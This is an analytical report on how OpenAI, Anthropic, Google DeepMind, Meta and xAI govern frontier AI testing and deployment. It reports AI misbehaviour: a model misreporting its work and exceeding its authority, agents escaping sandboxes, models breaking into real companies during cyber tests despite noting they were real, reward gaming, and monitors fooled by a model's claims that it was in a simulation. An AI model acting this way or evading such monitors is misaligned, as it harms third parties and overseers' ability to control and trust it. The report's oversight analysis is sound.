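OpenAI continued to release other models. Its *Safety* page lists a system card for GPT-6.1 Terra on 26 October and the launch of GPT-6 Cyber on 5 November, but no release of GPT-6.1 Astra by 9 November. On 18 November, OpenAI still gave GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of a model it was holding back.

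### Safety cases before training continues

Also on 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that structured safety documentation "should be required" before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces such cases to safety-critical industries. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had already argued that AI developers should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop as well as to deploy. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because the new and complex behaviour that emerges at each level of capability makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

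The guidelines require evidence about the training itself. Developers would search the training tasks for flaws that reward cheating and adjust the automated graders to penalise models that exploit those flaws. The graders would not see the model's chain of thought, because a model rewarded for harmless-looking reasoning may learn to hide its intentions. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, developers would also check whether the model recognises when it is being tested and specify which results would block the run.

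Other evidence would cover what happens if the training fails to produce good behaviour. Staff would attack the sandboxes using versions of the model saved during training, and monitors would have to be able to page someone and pause the run automatically. Records of what agents did would go into storage that nobody can alter. After an incident, staff would look for the root cause and write a postmortem, and the company would publish the findings.

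The research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist would approve the run, according to thezvi. The guidelines also include recorded dissents and pre-mortems, in which staff imagine that the run has gone wrong and explain how. If all three approvers must sign, the head of safety could stop a frontier training run, a power the Preparedness Framework does not provide, but if the chief scientist can settle disagreements, the head of safety would remain an adviser. thezvi would add the board and members of the technical staff to the approvers, so that no single level of management holds all the power to block a run.

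A safety case also makes missing evidence count against the developers instead of the testers. Suppose the coding agent in the invented example had stayed off the forbidden server in all ten runs. If testers had to prove danger, they would have nothing to report and the project would go ahead. Under a safety case, the developers have to prove safety, and ten clean runs are far too few for that. They would need hundreds, or a demonstration that the agent cannot reach the server whatever it tries.

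This change could have mattered on 7 July, when OpenAI resumed cyber tests after repairing the hijacked server. Anyone who wanted to restart them would have had to explain why the agents would not find another way out. OpenAI's 30-minute rule puts a similar burden on staff, but only after a monitor has raised an alarm, while a safety case would be required even without an alarm.

The people who want to proceed also assemble the argument for doing so, which is a weakness because they can properly address every hazard they have thought of and still miss the one that matters. thezvi shares this worry about the guidelines, and would also count an attempt to break the rules as an incident even when a safeguard prevents it. Recorded dissents help only if the approvers have to answer them. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, according to The Indian Express, so they would not have governed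 the decision to release GPT-6.1 Astra.

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi reports that OpenAI hired four outside groups in November for assessments "complementing our safety cases". OpenAI does not appear to have published a completed safety case, and it is not publicly known whether anyone prepared one before training resumed on 1 October.

On 30 November Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed a similar burden of proof for the whole industry. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), developers would have to show that their safeguards were sufficient before building models beyond agreed levels of capability, and the first level would depend on whether they could reliably monitor a model's behaviour. Altman and Brockman cited the competitive disadvantage caused by the September pause as a reason for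 common standards.

The proposed limits would be based on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text, and on other tests. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has conceded that perplexity scores are hard to compare between laboratories and don't reflect improvements from step-by-step reasoning. A model could therefore become more dangerous without crossing a limit based on perplexity alone. OpenAI also did not say how anyone would enforce the limits.

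### Did the tests or the incidents change OpenAI's course?

A test binds a company when a bad result stops its leaders from doing something they otherwise would have done. GPT-6.1 Astra is the best candidate for such a case. OpenAI had planned to release it in October, and no regulator appears to have demanded that it stop. But a model that misreports its own work is also a poor product, and Altman's explanation suggests that the company might have dropped it for that reason alone. The decision about its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, was harder because that model was valuable as well as dangerous. OpenAI released it less than a month after saying that it could not rule out Critical capability. The Preparedness Framework permits this if OpenAI's leadership judges the safeguards good enough.

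The competing explanation is that OpenAI acted because of public incidents and outside pressure. The order of events allows a partial check.

| Action | What prompted it | What outsiders knew at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Long-horizon model withdrawn from employees | Misbehaviour during monitored internal use | The GitHub post was visible, but the Hugging Face break-in had not happened |
| Two-week pause in reinforcement learning | The break-in; OpenAI also cited Astra's results for the wider slowdown | Uncertain, because OpenAI has not published the start date |
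| Astra work below the new security standard paused | Capability tests and expert assessments | The break-in was public; Astra's results were not |
| Frontier training stopped for 11 days | An agent's escape on 20 September | OpenAI reported this escape on 25 September |
| GPT-6.1 Astra shelved | Poor results in alignment tests | Earlier incidents were public; these results were not |

Anger over the Hugging Face break-in cannot explain why OpenAI withdrew the long-horizon model. If OpenAI's count is right, the 11-day pause began on 20 September, before the September escape was publicized, so the publicity did not prompt it. However, the company was already under investigation by then and could expect another escape to become public.

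Outside pressure may still have influenced OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra. Altman had joined calls for slower AI development earlier in September, according to Rai, so releasing a model known to exceed its authority a few weeks later would have been hard to defend. Florida's attorney general also asked for an emergency order to halt ChatGPT's development, thezvi reports, but that request came at about the time the decision became public, probably too late to have caused it.

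Neither explanation fits every case. Both broad pauses in training followed real escapes, while test results alone led OpenAI to restrict Astra and shelve one version of it. The hold on the largest run is harder to classify because the company gave both reasons. Internal findings clearly influenced these decisions, but outsiders know of no rule that would have forced unwilling executives to make them. OpenAI could make such a rule visible by publishing its pass marks before it tests a model, then reporting every exception and naming who approved it.

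## Anthropic's responsible scaling officer, risk reports and staff reporting channel

At Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) decide whether the company understands a model's severe risks well enough to go ahead. The RSO is the executive responsible for carrying out the company's Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic published the first version of this frontier safety framework in September 2023 and rewrote it as version 3.0 in February 2026. It has amended the policy four times since, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July.

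### From a test result to a decision

Test results reach these two people mainly through risk reports, in which Anthropic assesses the severe risks from its models and the safeguards against them. The company publishes a report every three to six months. Each one covers all public models and any internal model that could pose significantly greater risks than the models in earlier reports, either by acting against its developers' intentions in a high-stakes setting or by automating research. The reports always include internal models that do large-scale research entirely by themselves.

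Anthropic's subject experts assess the risks and draft the report. They describe the test results, the safeguards and the remaining risk, and explain whether the benefits justify that risk. Other employees comment on weak methods, gaps in the analysis and missing evidence. The chief executive and the RSO receive the report with these comments. They make the "ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate and on any development or deployment plans that depend on it.

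They must then promptly send the report, their decisions and the internal comments to the board. Directors can therefore see what employees objected to, whereas OpenAI's framework does not require anyone to tell its board committee about a rejected recommendation.

The policy does not explain what happens if the chief executive and the RSO disagree. If both must approve, the RSO has stop authority, which OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group lacks. The RSO's listed duties support this reading because they include approving "relevant" development and deployment decisions. But Anthropic does not define "relevant", and the policy has no rule on who can appoint or remove the RSO. An RSO whom the chief executive could replace at will would find it hard to refuse approval.

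Another weakness is that a risk report can expose a bad decision about internal use but come too late to prevent it. Only the RSO's approval could do that. Suppose the coding agent from the earlier invented example belonged to Anthropic. The experts could cite its forbidden log-ins as evidence of how the model behaves, but the next report might be months away. If Anthropic determined that the model posed significantly greater risks than those it had already analysed in public, it would have 30 days to publish an analysis, and engineers could use the agent in the meantime. The next risk report would then explain how the company had decided to deploy the agent and whether the decision still looked reasonable.

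In November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on future models, according to The Standard's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*. Testers could use those two weeks to find faults, although employees may still use the model for other work.

The reports have already given outsiders new information. In August, Anthropic disclosed an internal model more capable than Claude Mythos 5, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). The company also raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from very low to low.

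### What the Long-Term Benefit Trust can do

The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic and elect some of its directors, receives the same papers as the board. Ordinarily, both bodies learn of a decision after the chief executive and the responsible scaling officer have made it.

The exception is a decision that relies heavily on what Anthropic calls marginal risk, the argument that a dangerous model adds little to the total danger because competitors' models pose similar risks. In that case, the board and the Trust must both approve the report, so either can block the decision. The rule makes sense because a company under competitive pressure will find this argument attractive. But if the chief executive and the RSO conclude that the risk is low in absolute terms, they need neither approval.

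Version 3.2, which took effect in April 2026, gave the Trust three further powers. It can request a public or private outside review of all or part of a risk report. It must approve the reviewers, whereas under version 3.0 Anthropic only had to consult it. It also receives regular briefings on training, test results, safeguards and risk analyses. The Trust can now check management's account with experts it has approved, but it still cannot ordinarily halt a release by itself.

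Unless the Trust asks for a review, Anthropic must commission one only if the report covers a model that has crossed the company's threshold for automating AI research and the public version omits information that an outside researcher would need to judge the risk. The chief executive, the RSO, the board and the Trust can each declare that the public version omits such information. Reviewers receive the report within a week of the board and the Trust receiving it and have 30 days to comment, so their criticism may arrive after the decision. Anthropic hopes eventually to have reviewers comment before the decision.

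### Who reads the full text

Under version 3.0, all staff with regular security clearance could read the final report without redactions. Version 3.4 reduced this to at least 200 employees.

| Reader | What they receive under version 3.4 | What they can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executive and RSO | The report, internal comments and any outside comments available | Approve it and decide on the plans that depend on it |
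| Board and Trust | The report, the decisions and the internal comments | Approve or refuse if marginal risk plays a major role; the Trust can also request an outside review |
| At least 200 employees | The full text | Raise concerns, including about what the public version leaves out |
| All staff with regular clearance | A minimally redacted text | Raise concerns about what they can see |
| Outside reviewers, if there is a review | Everything except what the law or Anthropic's legal rights require it to withhold | Publish their assessment without disclosing confidential information |
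| The public | A redacted text that discloses each redaction and usually gives a brief reason | Compare it with later reports and with any outside review |

Anthropic gave its growth as one reason for the change. It also expects some information to be important to the risk assessment but too sensitive to share widely. For example, a report might describe a way around the filters against biological weapons, or the kinds of behaviour that the company's monitors don't detect, and a thief or an extremist could use either.

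But if the sensitive information is important to the assessment, the redacted text lacks some of the evidence for its conclusions. A biologist who reads that the filters are adequate, but not how testers got past them, cannot check that claim. Anthropic also relies on employees who have read the full text to object if the public version conceals too much, and fewer people can now do that.

A rough calculation suggests that a limited group can be a reasonable compromise. Suppose each reader has a 1 in 10,000 chance of leaking the text in a year and a 1 per cent chance of spotting and reporting a serious error. With 200 readers, the chance of a leak that year is about 2 per cent, and the chance that at least one reader reports the error is about 87 per cent. Expanding the group to 3,000 would raise the chance of a leak to about 26 per cent but add little scrutiny.

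These figures are invented, and the result depends on readers noticing different things. Two hundred managers who share the same assumptions might all miss an error that one tester would see at once. The policy does not specify who chooses the 200 readers or how. Anthropic could strengthen the arrangement by always including the people who ran the tests and some specialists who did not work on the report.

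### The stress-testing team's review

Before risk reports became routine, Anthropic tried a similar format on a narrower subject. Its 2025 pilot report covered the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, meaning actions the models might take on their own that would contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. Anthropic judged this risk very low but not negligible.

METR and Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing Team, a separate group within the company, reviewed the pilot. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic gave the evaluators both redacted and unredacted drafts so they could judge what public readers would miss.

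Both groups influenced the text of the report through several rounds of revision. Both endorsed its conclusion about the level of risk but still had concerns about particular arguments and the quality of some evidence. This is more informative than plain approval because it shows that the conclusion held up better under review than some of the reasoning behind it. The internal team's agreement is somewhat weaker evidence than METR's because the team's members work for the company whose models they were assessing.

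In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) wrote that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automated AI research, but that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective. It had therefore promised a sabotage report for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. Outside review continued in March, when METR (2026) published separate reviews of two versions of the Opus 4.6 report and an account of how the reviews differed. In May, after reviewing a section of Anthropic's first full risk report, METR (2026) expected the company to revise the public text.

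Anthropic's requirement for internal review is weaker than it was at first. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) committed the company to getting comprehensive feedback from "separate internal reviewers". The current text commits it only to seek comprehensive internal feedback, which could come from the report writers' closest colleagues. Anthropic described its April amendments, one of which concerned internal feedback, as mostly clarifications. The stress-testing team may well continue to review the reports, but the company would not be breaking its policy if the team stopped.

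### Reporting a breach of the policy

Employees who believe that Anthropic has broken the Responsible Scaling Policy can report it anonymously or under their own names. The responsible scaling officer (RSO) receives these reports and must deal with them. This creates a conflict of interest, because the RSO also interprets the policy and approves many of the decisions that employees might complain about. Staff can therefore report to at least one executive who does not answer to the RSO. If the complaint concerns the RSO's own conduct, at least one recipient must be a member of the board.

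Anthropic promises to investigate reports promptly, correct confirmed breaches in proportion to their seriousness, and keep a record of each report and its outcome. The board receives a quarterly update on all reports, including unconfirmed ones. If the company confirms a breach that involves a material safety risk, it must tell the board promptly, and it may also tell the public. The quarterly update is a useful safeguard because an investigator who dismisses a complaint too easily knows that directors will still hear about the complaint.

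The channel does not cover other violations of law or other misconduct, which Anthropic handles under separate policies, according to AIWI, an organisation that supports whistleblowers in AI. It appears to be open to research partners and evaluation organisations as well as employees, and people can report anonymously through NAVEX, an outside service. In February 2026 Anthropic expanded the reporting channels and added a way for employees to ask informally whether something might be a violation, which should help people who are uneasy but do not want to accuse a colleague.

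For a tester, the main limit of the noncompliance procedure is that it only covers breaches of the policy. The more the policy leaves to judgement, the fewer decisions count as breaches. If the chief executive and the RSO read her finding, disagree and approve the model, they have followed the policy. She can object in the internal comments, which go to the board, but she has no grounds for a noncompliance complaint.

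Anthropic also promises to protect people who make reports from retaliation, and not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns. The Responsible Scaling Policy itself does not specify who would decide whether, for example, a poor performance review was retaliation. Worried testers will often tell their line manager first, but the policy has no rule for line managers, so any duty to pass on a concern would have to come from the separate noncompliance policy.

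### Lapses that Anthropic has disclosed

In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed four ways it had fallen short of the first version of its policy. It had finished one round of tests three days late. It had also changed its autonomy tests without updating the policy, although the policy's ambiguous wording may have required an update. Some tests omitted basic techniques for getting a model's best performance, such as keeping the best of several attempts. In one area, testers had not designed their tests to show the required safety margin between current models and dangerous ones.

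Anthropic judged that none of this had created more than minimal risk. It responded partly by relaxing the rules. It doubled the interval between tests to six months and dropped the fixed margin. The longer interval made sense because the three-month deadline had pushed teams to test often rather than well. Under the new interval, though, a similar delay would no longer count as a lapse.

The August 2026 risk report disclosed a more serious lapse. In May 2025, Anthropic first deployed models with classifiers, automated filters that block conversations about making biological weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters did not run on contractors' conversations until April 2026. A company can identify its contractors more easily than anonymous customers, so the figure of 133 million overstates the danger. But the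 gap lasted eleven months in one of the areas that Anthropic takes most seriously.

Testing the filters more aggressively might not have revealed this. In October Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) announced that the company had finished building an automated red-teaming system for its biological weapons filters. The goal was to match or exceed everyone in its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for finding ways past the filters. Such a system measures how hard a filter is to beat, but checking whether the filter is switched on everywhere requires a different test, such as sending a harmless message through every route to the model.

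Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes cases in which human reviewers wrongly dismissed warnings from automated monitors as false alarms. The monitors had flagged faulty training environments (the tasks on which a model practises), which stayed in training longer than they should have as a result. Many of the faults let a model earn rewards by cheating. The company is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a warning.

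In other cases staff acted on what they found. In February 2026 staff discarded three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview after noticing signs that the model was gaming its rewards. In April Anthropic froze changes to its training environments for about a month and flagged more than 10 per cent of them for repair. Anthropic does not name the people who made these decisions, so the cases are better evidence of the company's willingness to act than of its testers' authority.

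The lapses a company discloses partly reflect how candid it is, so a company that published less might look better without being safer. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, was sceptical of the reports at first but came to value them because Anthropic revealed alarming facts that it did not have to disclose. He would have expected mistakes at least as bad as those it reported.

### The pledge to pause

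GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that under the original policy, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. The summary in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models without such safeguards. Version 3.0 dropped this unconditional pledge.

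Anthropic changed its policy because, in its view, the danger depends on what every developer does. It argued that if it paused while less careful companies continued, those companies would set the pace of development, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research on the most capable models. The new policy therefore separates what Anthropic will do regardless of other companies from what it recommends for the whole industry.

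Anthropic kept two narrower promises to delay, both for "highly capable" models, which are those that have crossed the threshold for automating AI research. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models have contained the risk, it will delay until its own protection is at least as good as theirs. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether either situation applies.

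The threshold has also been hard to define. Anthropic's models cross it if they could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress runs at twice its earlier pace, plausibly because of automated research. The company revised the definition in April and again in July 2026. Under the July version, Anthropic would not count the threshold as crossed if AI tools were greatly speeding up research but other factors were slowing it down by as much. The company's own judgement therefore determines when its strictest promises begin to apply.

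In November the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had activated part of the policy, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026). AI wrote this Swedish article from the newspaper's headline and introduction, so it is weak evidence of what Anthropic did.

The policy advocate Nathan Calvin criticised version 3.0 for abandoning Anthropic's unilateral commitments to slow down or stop. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, recounts that Amodei replied with a list of costly decisions, including delaying Mythos and filtering biological content aggressively. These examples are evidence that Anthropic sometimes puts safety ahead of revenue, but they do not answer Calvin's criticism that nothing obliges the company to do so next time.

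The change also affects testers. Under the old pledge, a finding that a model had crossed a threshold could stop the company's work if the safeguards were not ready. This gave everyone a reason to hope for a different result, and the judgement was already becoming more subjective. Testers can now report a dangerous capability without automatically halting a project, which may make it easier to be frank. But the chief executive and the RSO can now accept the finding in full and still go ahead.

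Anthropic has since slowed down without the pledge. In November, Amodei said it had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, and would wait longer if its safety and security work was not good enough by then. It had also recently paused the general release of new frontier models, The Standard reports. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the risk of losing control of a model depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold it back. The delays show that Anthropic is willing, but that could change as competitors catch up.

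### Evaluations that reached real companies

On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during cyber tests. The company said nobody there had noticed at the time. The tests ran in environments built by a partner, Irregular, and a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the environments connected to the internet. The models had been told in their instructions that they had no internet access.

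Anthropic began to search records of its own tests on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that staff stopped all cyber tests that day and by the next day had found three incidents among 141,006 test runs. On 27 July, Anthropic notified Irregular and the affected organisations, though it had trouble reaching one of them. This notice came much faster than OpenAI's notice to Australia about the Medicare breach.

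In the first incident, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target. It extracted passwords and reached a database containing several hundred rows of live data. In all four runs, the model wrote in its reasoning that the system was real, but it continued. In the second, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, a public library of Python programs. Fifteen real systems installed the package in about an hour, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's systems. In the third, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into a company's application, then stopped after concluding that the target was real.

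Anthropic initially described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, which had attacked real systems because they thought the systems were part of the exercise. It withdrew much of that explanation in September. In a longer assessment, Anthropic wrote that the models' reasoning had been biased towards believing they were in a simulation, despite considerable evidence that they were not. Researchers reran Mythos 5 from points in the original record and varied the evidence it saw. Stronger hints that the internet was real made little difference, and the model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

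The first search had also missed an incident. While collecting records for METR in August, staff found more tests with internet access, including one that involved a January break-in by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. It was the earliest known break-in and had gone unnoticed for about seven months. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found no other case as serious.

Because Anthropic published within a week of the discovery, its first account was incomplete and too favourable to the models. Publishing quickly was still the better choice, because the affected organisations needed the warning more than an explanation of the models' reasoning. Neither of the two that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had detected the intrusion. The company could have avoided most of the embarrassment by reporting what the models did and leaving open why they did it.

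### The changes announced on 31 August

Anthropic briefly paused its internal cyber tests and paused external cyber tests of unreleased models for longer. It also paused the riskier kinds of reinforcement learning for several weeks. By 31 August, both kinds of test and most of the training had resumed, but some high-risk training environments remained paused.

The main new safeguard is a classifier that monitors tests as they run. If a model tries to escape its test environment or unexpectedly reaches the internet, the classifier automatically blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. With an automatic stop, the OpenAI staff who advised letting a test continue on 27 June would instead have been deciding whether to restart it.

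Anthropic also moved its high-risk internal cyber tests to better isolated systems and asked outside testers to follow similar rules. Before every evaluation, testers should check that the environment has no internet connection, try to break out of it under supervision, and confirm that the task has a solution. A model facing an impossible task is more likely to look for another way to complete it. Instructions should forbid internet access rather than only tell the model it has none, which can mislead the model if someone has made a mistake.

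According to the September assessment, Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after the event and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because they accepted the model's repeated claims that it was in a simulation. The live classifiers reliably caught such behaviour. The same weakness could affect OpenAI's monitoring of its models' reasoning if a model gives a false but convincing account of its situation.

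Anthropic had started a large security effort in April, before it knew of any break-in, and moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Anthropic concedes that this effort overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside partners. For most test records, staff reviewed only a sample, and only after the tests had finished. Those responsible for security had concentrated on protecting Anthropic's own systems, but the dangerous activity took place in someone else's environment.

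The published changes are mostly technical. Anthropic does not specify who receives the classifier's alert, how quickly that person must respond or who may approve a restart. Congressman Greg Casar asked about the company's escalation rules in August and complained in a second letter that it had not fully answered (Casar, 2026). He also asked whether anyone at Anthropic or Irregular had noticed unusual network traffic before 23 July and who was responsible for checking the logs. The monitoring was at fault if nobody had that job, but if someone saw the traffic and assumed it was part of the test, Anthropic had the same problem as OpenAI.

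METR's agreement with Anthropic lets it investigate for an initial eight weeks, examine records from outside the period of the incidents, and interview employees, who may share confidential information.

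## Who decides at Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Meta names two executives who decide whether it deploys a powerful AI model. Google DeepMind, the Google laboratory that develops the Gemini models, leaves the decision to an unspecified "appropriate governance function". xAI, Elon Musk's company, which develops the chatbot Grok, does not name any person or body in its rules on accepting a risk.

All three companies rewrote their frontier safety frameworks in 2026. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, appeared in April, as did the second version of Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026) took effect on 30 June. The table covers five questions for each company. The answers for xAI come from its rules on risk management and incidents.

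| Question | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives test results? | Experts analyse them after an alert; the governance function reviews the assessment of the remaining risk | The chief AI officer and the director of alignment and risk | Not stated; xAI documents the results |
| Who makes recommendations? | Not stated | Not stated; research or product teams and other reviewers comment on the remaining risk | Not stated |
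| Who decides on deployment? | "The appropriate governance function" | The chief AI officer or the director of alignment and risk | Not stated |
| Who can stop work? | The governance function can refuse some deployments; not stated for training | The same two executives can refuse a deployment; not stated for training | Not stated; xAI "may" shut a system down |
| Must someone retest after a fix? | Yes, before outside release, if the model has reached a capability threshold | Yes, before deployment, if the model's risk is high or critical | Not stated; another round of assessment is optional |

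"Not stated" refers only to the published document. Employees may have fuller instructions. Google DeepMind writes that responsibilities are "clearly defined and allocated across all levels of the organization", so its testers may know exactly whom to call. Outsiders can't check that, and after an incident they couldn't tell whether the right people had made the decision.

### Google DeepMind's alerts and its missing councils

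Google DeepMind bases its testing on critical capability levels. Each describes the capabilities a model would need to contribute to severe harm if it had no added safeguards. The levels cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and the automation of AI research. In April 2026 the company added lower "tracked" levels for significant but less than severe harm. One of these concerns models that understand their situation and can get around basic oversight.

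Early-warning evaluations measure how close a model is to a critical level. Testers start from a specific threat, such as a criminal group preparing a cyberattack, and give the model the tools and computing power that a determined user might add. The company also sets an alert threshold slightly below each critical level, because a model may improve before the next assessment. For example, if solving 80 per cent of a set of hacking tasks would count as reaching the critical level, the company might set the alert at 60 per cent. These figures are invented, and the company can also use expert judgement to set a real threshold.

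When a model reaches the alert threshold, experts estimate how close it is to the critical level and how much danger it poses, and staff draw up a response plan. Most plans protect the model against theft and include safeguards on its use, such as further training, monitoring and checks on users' identity. Staff test the safeguards and assess the remaining risk. If the model has reached a critical level, they also write a safety case. The governance function must accept the remaining risk before the company releases the model to outsiders.

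A response plan may also include changing the alert threshold, if the experts find that the risk is acceptable and the model is still far from the critical level. This is sensible when a test has turned out to be much easier than the crime it is meant to represent. But a company in a hurry could change the threshold to avoid acting on a genuine warning, so it matters who approves the plan.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (February 2025) required corporate governance bodies to review and approve the response plan. The company gave three examples of these bodies: its AGI (artificial general intelligence) Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust & Compliance Council. The AGI Safety Council also had to periodically review how the company was applying the framework.

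Seven months later, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), version 3.0, no longer named any council or required anyone to approve a response plan. The company also removed a sentence allowing a plan to pause deployment or further development until adequate safeguards were available. Version 3.1 restored none of this. The governance function still has to accept the remaining risk before certain deployments, but the framework names no approver for a plan that only moves the alert threshold.

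The councils may well still meet, and the old wording gave them only as examples, joined by "and/or", so the company could choose which one to consult. A company that often reorganises also has a practical reason not to publish its committees' names. But readers could once ask who sat on the AGI Safety Council and whether its members were also responsible for the launch, and now they have no named council to ask about.

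The outside commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* judges the April update an improvement overall but calls its new three-sentence governance section thin. The *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, found it unclear which internal body could halt a deployment independently of the executives. It recommended that Google DeepMind appoint an executive risk officer.

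Google DeepMind's governance function may consider marginal risk, for instance when a competitor already offers an equally capable model with weaker safeguards. The company treats this as one factor among several and, unlike Anthropic, does not require board approval for decisions that rely heavily on it.

The rules for internal deployment are narrower than those for outside release. The full capability assessment is required only before the company first gives a new model to outsiders. Internal use needs prior approval only if the model has reached a level for AI research or misalignment and employees want to use it for something high-risk, such as building security systems or automating AI research. Version 3.0 referred to "large scale" internal use instead of high-risk use. Risk is the better criterion, because one agent with access to security systems can do more damage than many that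 draft emails. But someone has to classify each use by risk, and the company has not published who does.

### Meta's two decision-makers

Meta makes its chief AI officer responsible for the whole process of testing and safeguards. The director of alignment and risk, who reports to that officer, carries out the work. Testers usually examine a version of the model without safeguards, and the two executives use the results to rate the model's risk as moderate or lower, high, or critical. A model is high-risk if its deployment could substantially contribute to one of the catastrophes Meta has defined, such as a cyberattack with large-scale casualties.

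Staff then add safeguards and assess the risk that remains. The research or product teams review this assessment, with people from other disciplines where necessary. Meta also has a central review process that can bring findings from any stage to senior decision-makers without waiting for the launch meeting. At the end, the chief AI officer or the director can ask for more tests, demand better safeguards or approve the model.

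The word "or" makes the framework ambiguous. Read literally, it lets the director approve a deployment alone, but another passage requires the chief AI officer's approval. On either reading, the chief AI officer can go ahead without the director's agreement. The director, who knows the results best, can therefore recommend a delay, and can impose one when the decision is the director's to make, but has no clear veto over a superior who wants to launch.

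One of Meta's rules takes effect automatically. In the cyber tests, a model gets ten attempts at each of a set of simple hacking challenges, and testers calculate how likely it is to succeed at least once. If the result is below 75 per cent in every category, Meta rates the risk as moderate or lower. If the model reaches 75 per cent in any category, Meta provisionally treats it as high-risk and cannot deploy it as planned until testers have finished testing it on a harder set of challenges. A model can reach 75 per cent even if it fails most attempts. If the attempts are independent and the tasks equally hard, a success rate of 13 per cent per attempt is enough, because 1 − 0.87¹⁰ is about 0.75.

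This resembles the temporary hold discussed in connection with OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group. The result itself delays the launch, so a tester doesn't have to persuade an executive first. But the hold lasts only until the harder tests are done, and it covers only harm that the challenges can measure.

Publishing numbers also lets outsiders dispute them. As an example of its standard for biological weapons, Meta requires a model to give safe answers to at least 80 per cent of a set of dangerous questions. The minimum falls to 40 per cent when testers use a typical collection of tricks to get round the safeguards, so a model could pass while answering more than half of those disguised questions unsafely. Meta says it may raise the figure for more dangerous models. A biologist might think 40 per cent is far too low, but Google DeepMind and xAI publish no comparable figure.

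Meta also withholds some evaluations from the teams that train the model, to reduce the risk that they train it specifically to pass them. Those teams still need enough detail to fix a fault, so a company can show them the failures from one set of questions and keep a second set hidden for the retest.

The April 2026 version of Meta's framework lists two changes to how the company responds to serious risks. The response to a critical risk went from "Stop" to "Develop with Mitigations", and the response to a high risk went from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". The new text is stricter than those labels suggest, because Meta may continue to develop a critical model only after it has completed its assessments and validated safeguards that bring the risk down to moderate or lower. Meta also lowered the threshold for a high or critical rating. A model previously had to "uniquely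 enable" a catastrophe, but now it generally need only contribute substantially to one. More models should therefore receive these ratings, though Meta is now more likely to respond by looking for safeguards than by halting work.

In April, Meta was still developing a procedure for employees to report breaches of the framework confidentially or anonymously. All reports will go to Meta's internal governance function, the chief AI officer and the director of alignment and risk, so a complaint that one of those two officers approved a model improperly would go to the person it is about. At Anthropic, a complaint about the responsible executive must also reach a member of the board. Meta's board oversees compliance in general, but the planned procedure does not send it the complaints.

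Muse Spark was the first model to go through the new process. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) reports that the company tested it with and without safeguards, using thousands of scenarios designed to find weaknesses. Meta concluded that the safeguards were strong and that the model could not act independently enough to escape control. The announcement does not identify who approved the release or mention any objections. Meta has promised that its reports on each model will explain the decision and the internal process behind it, so disagreements would naturally be recorded there.

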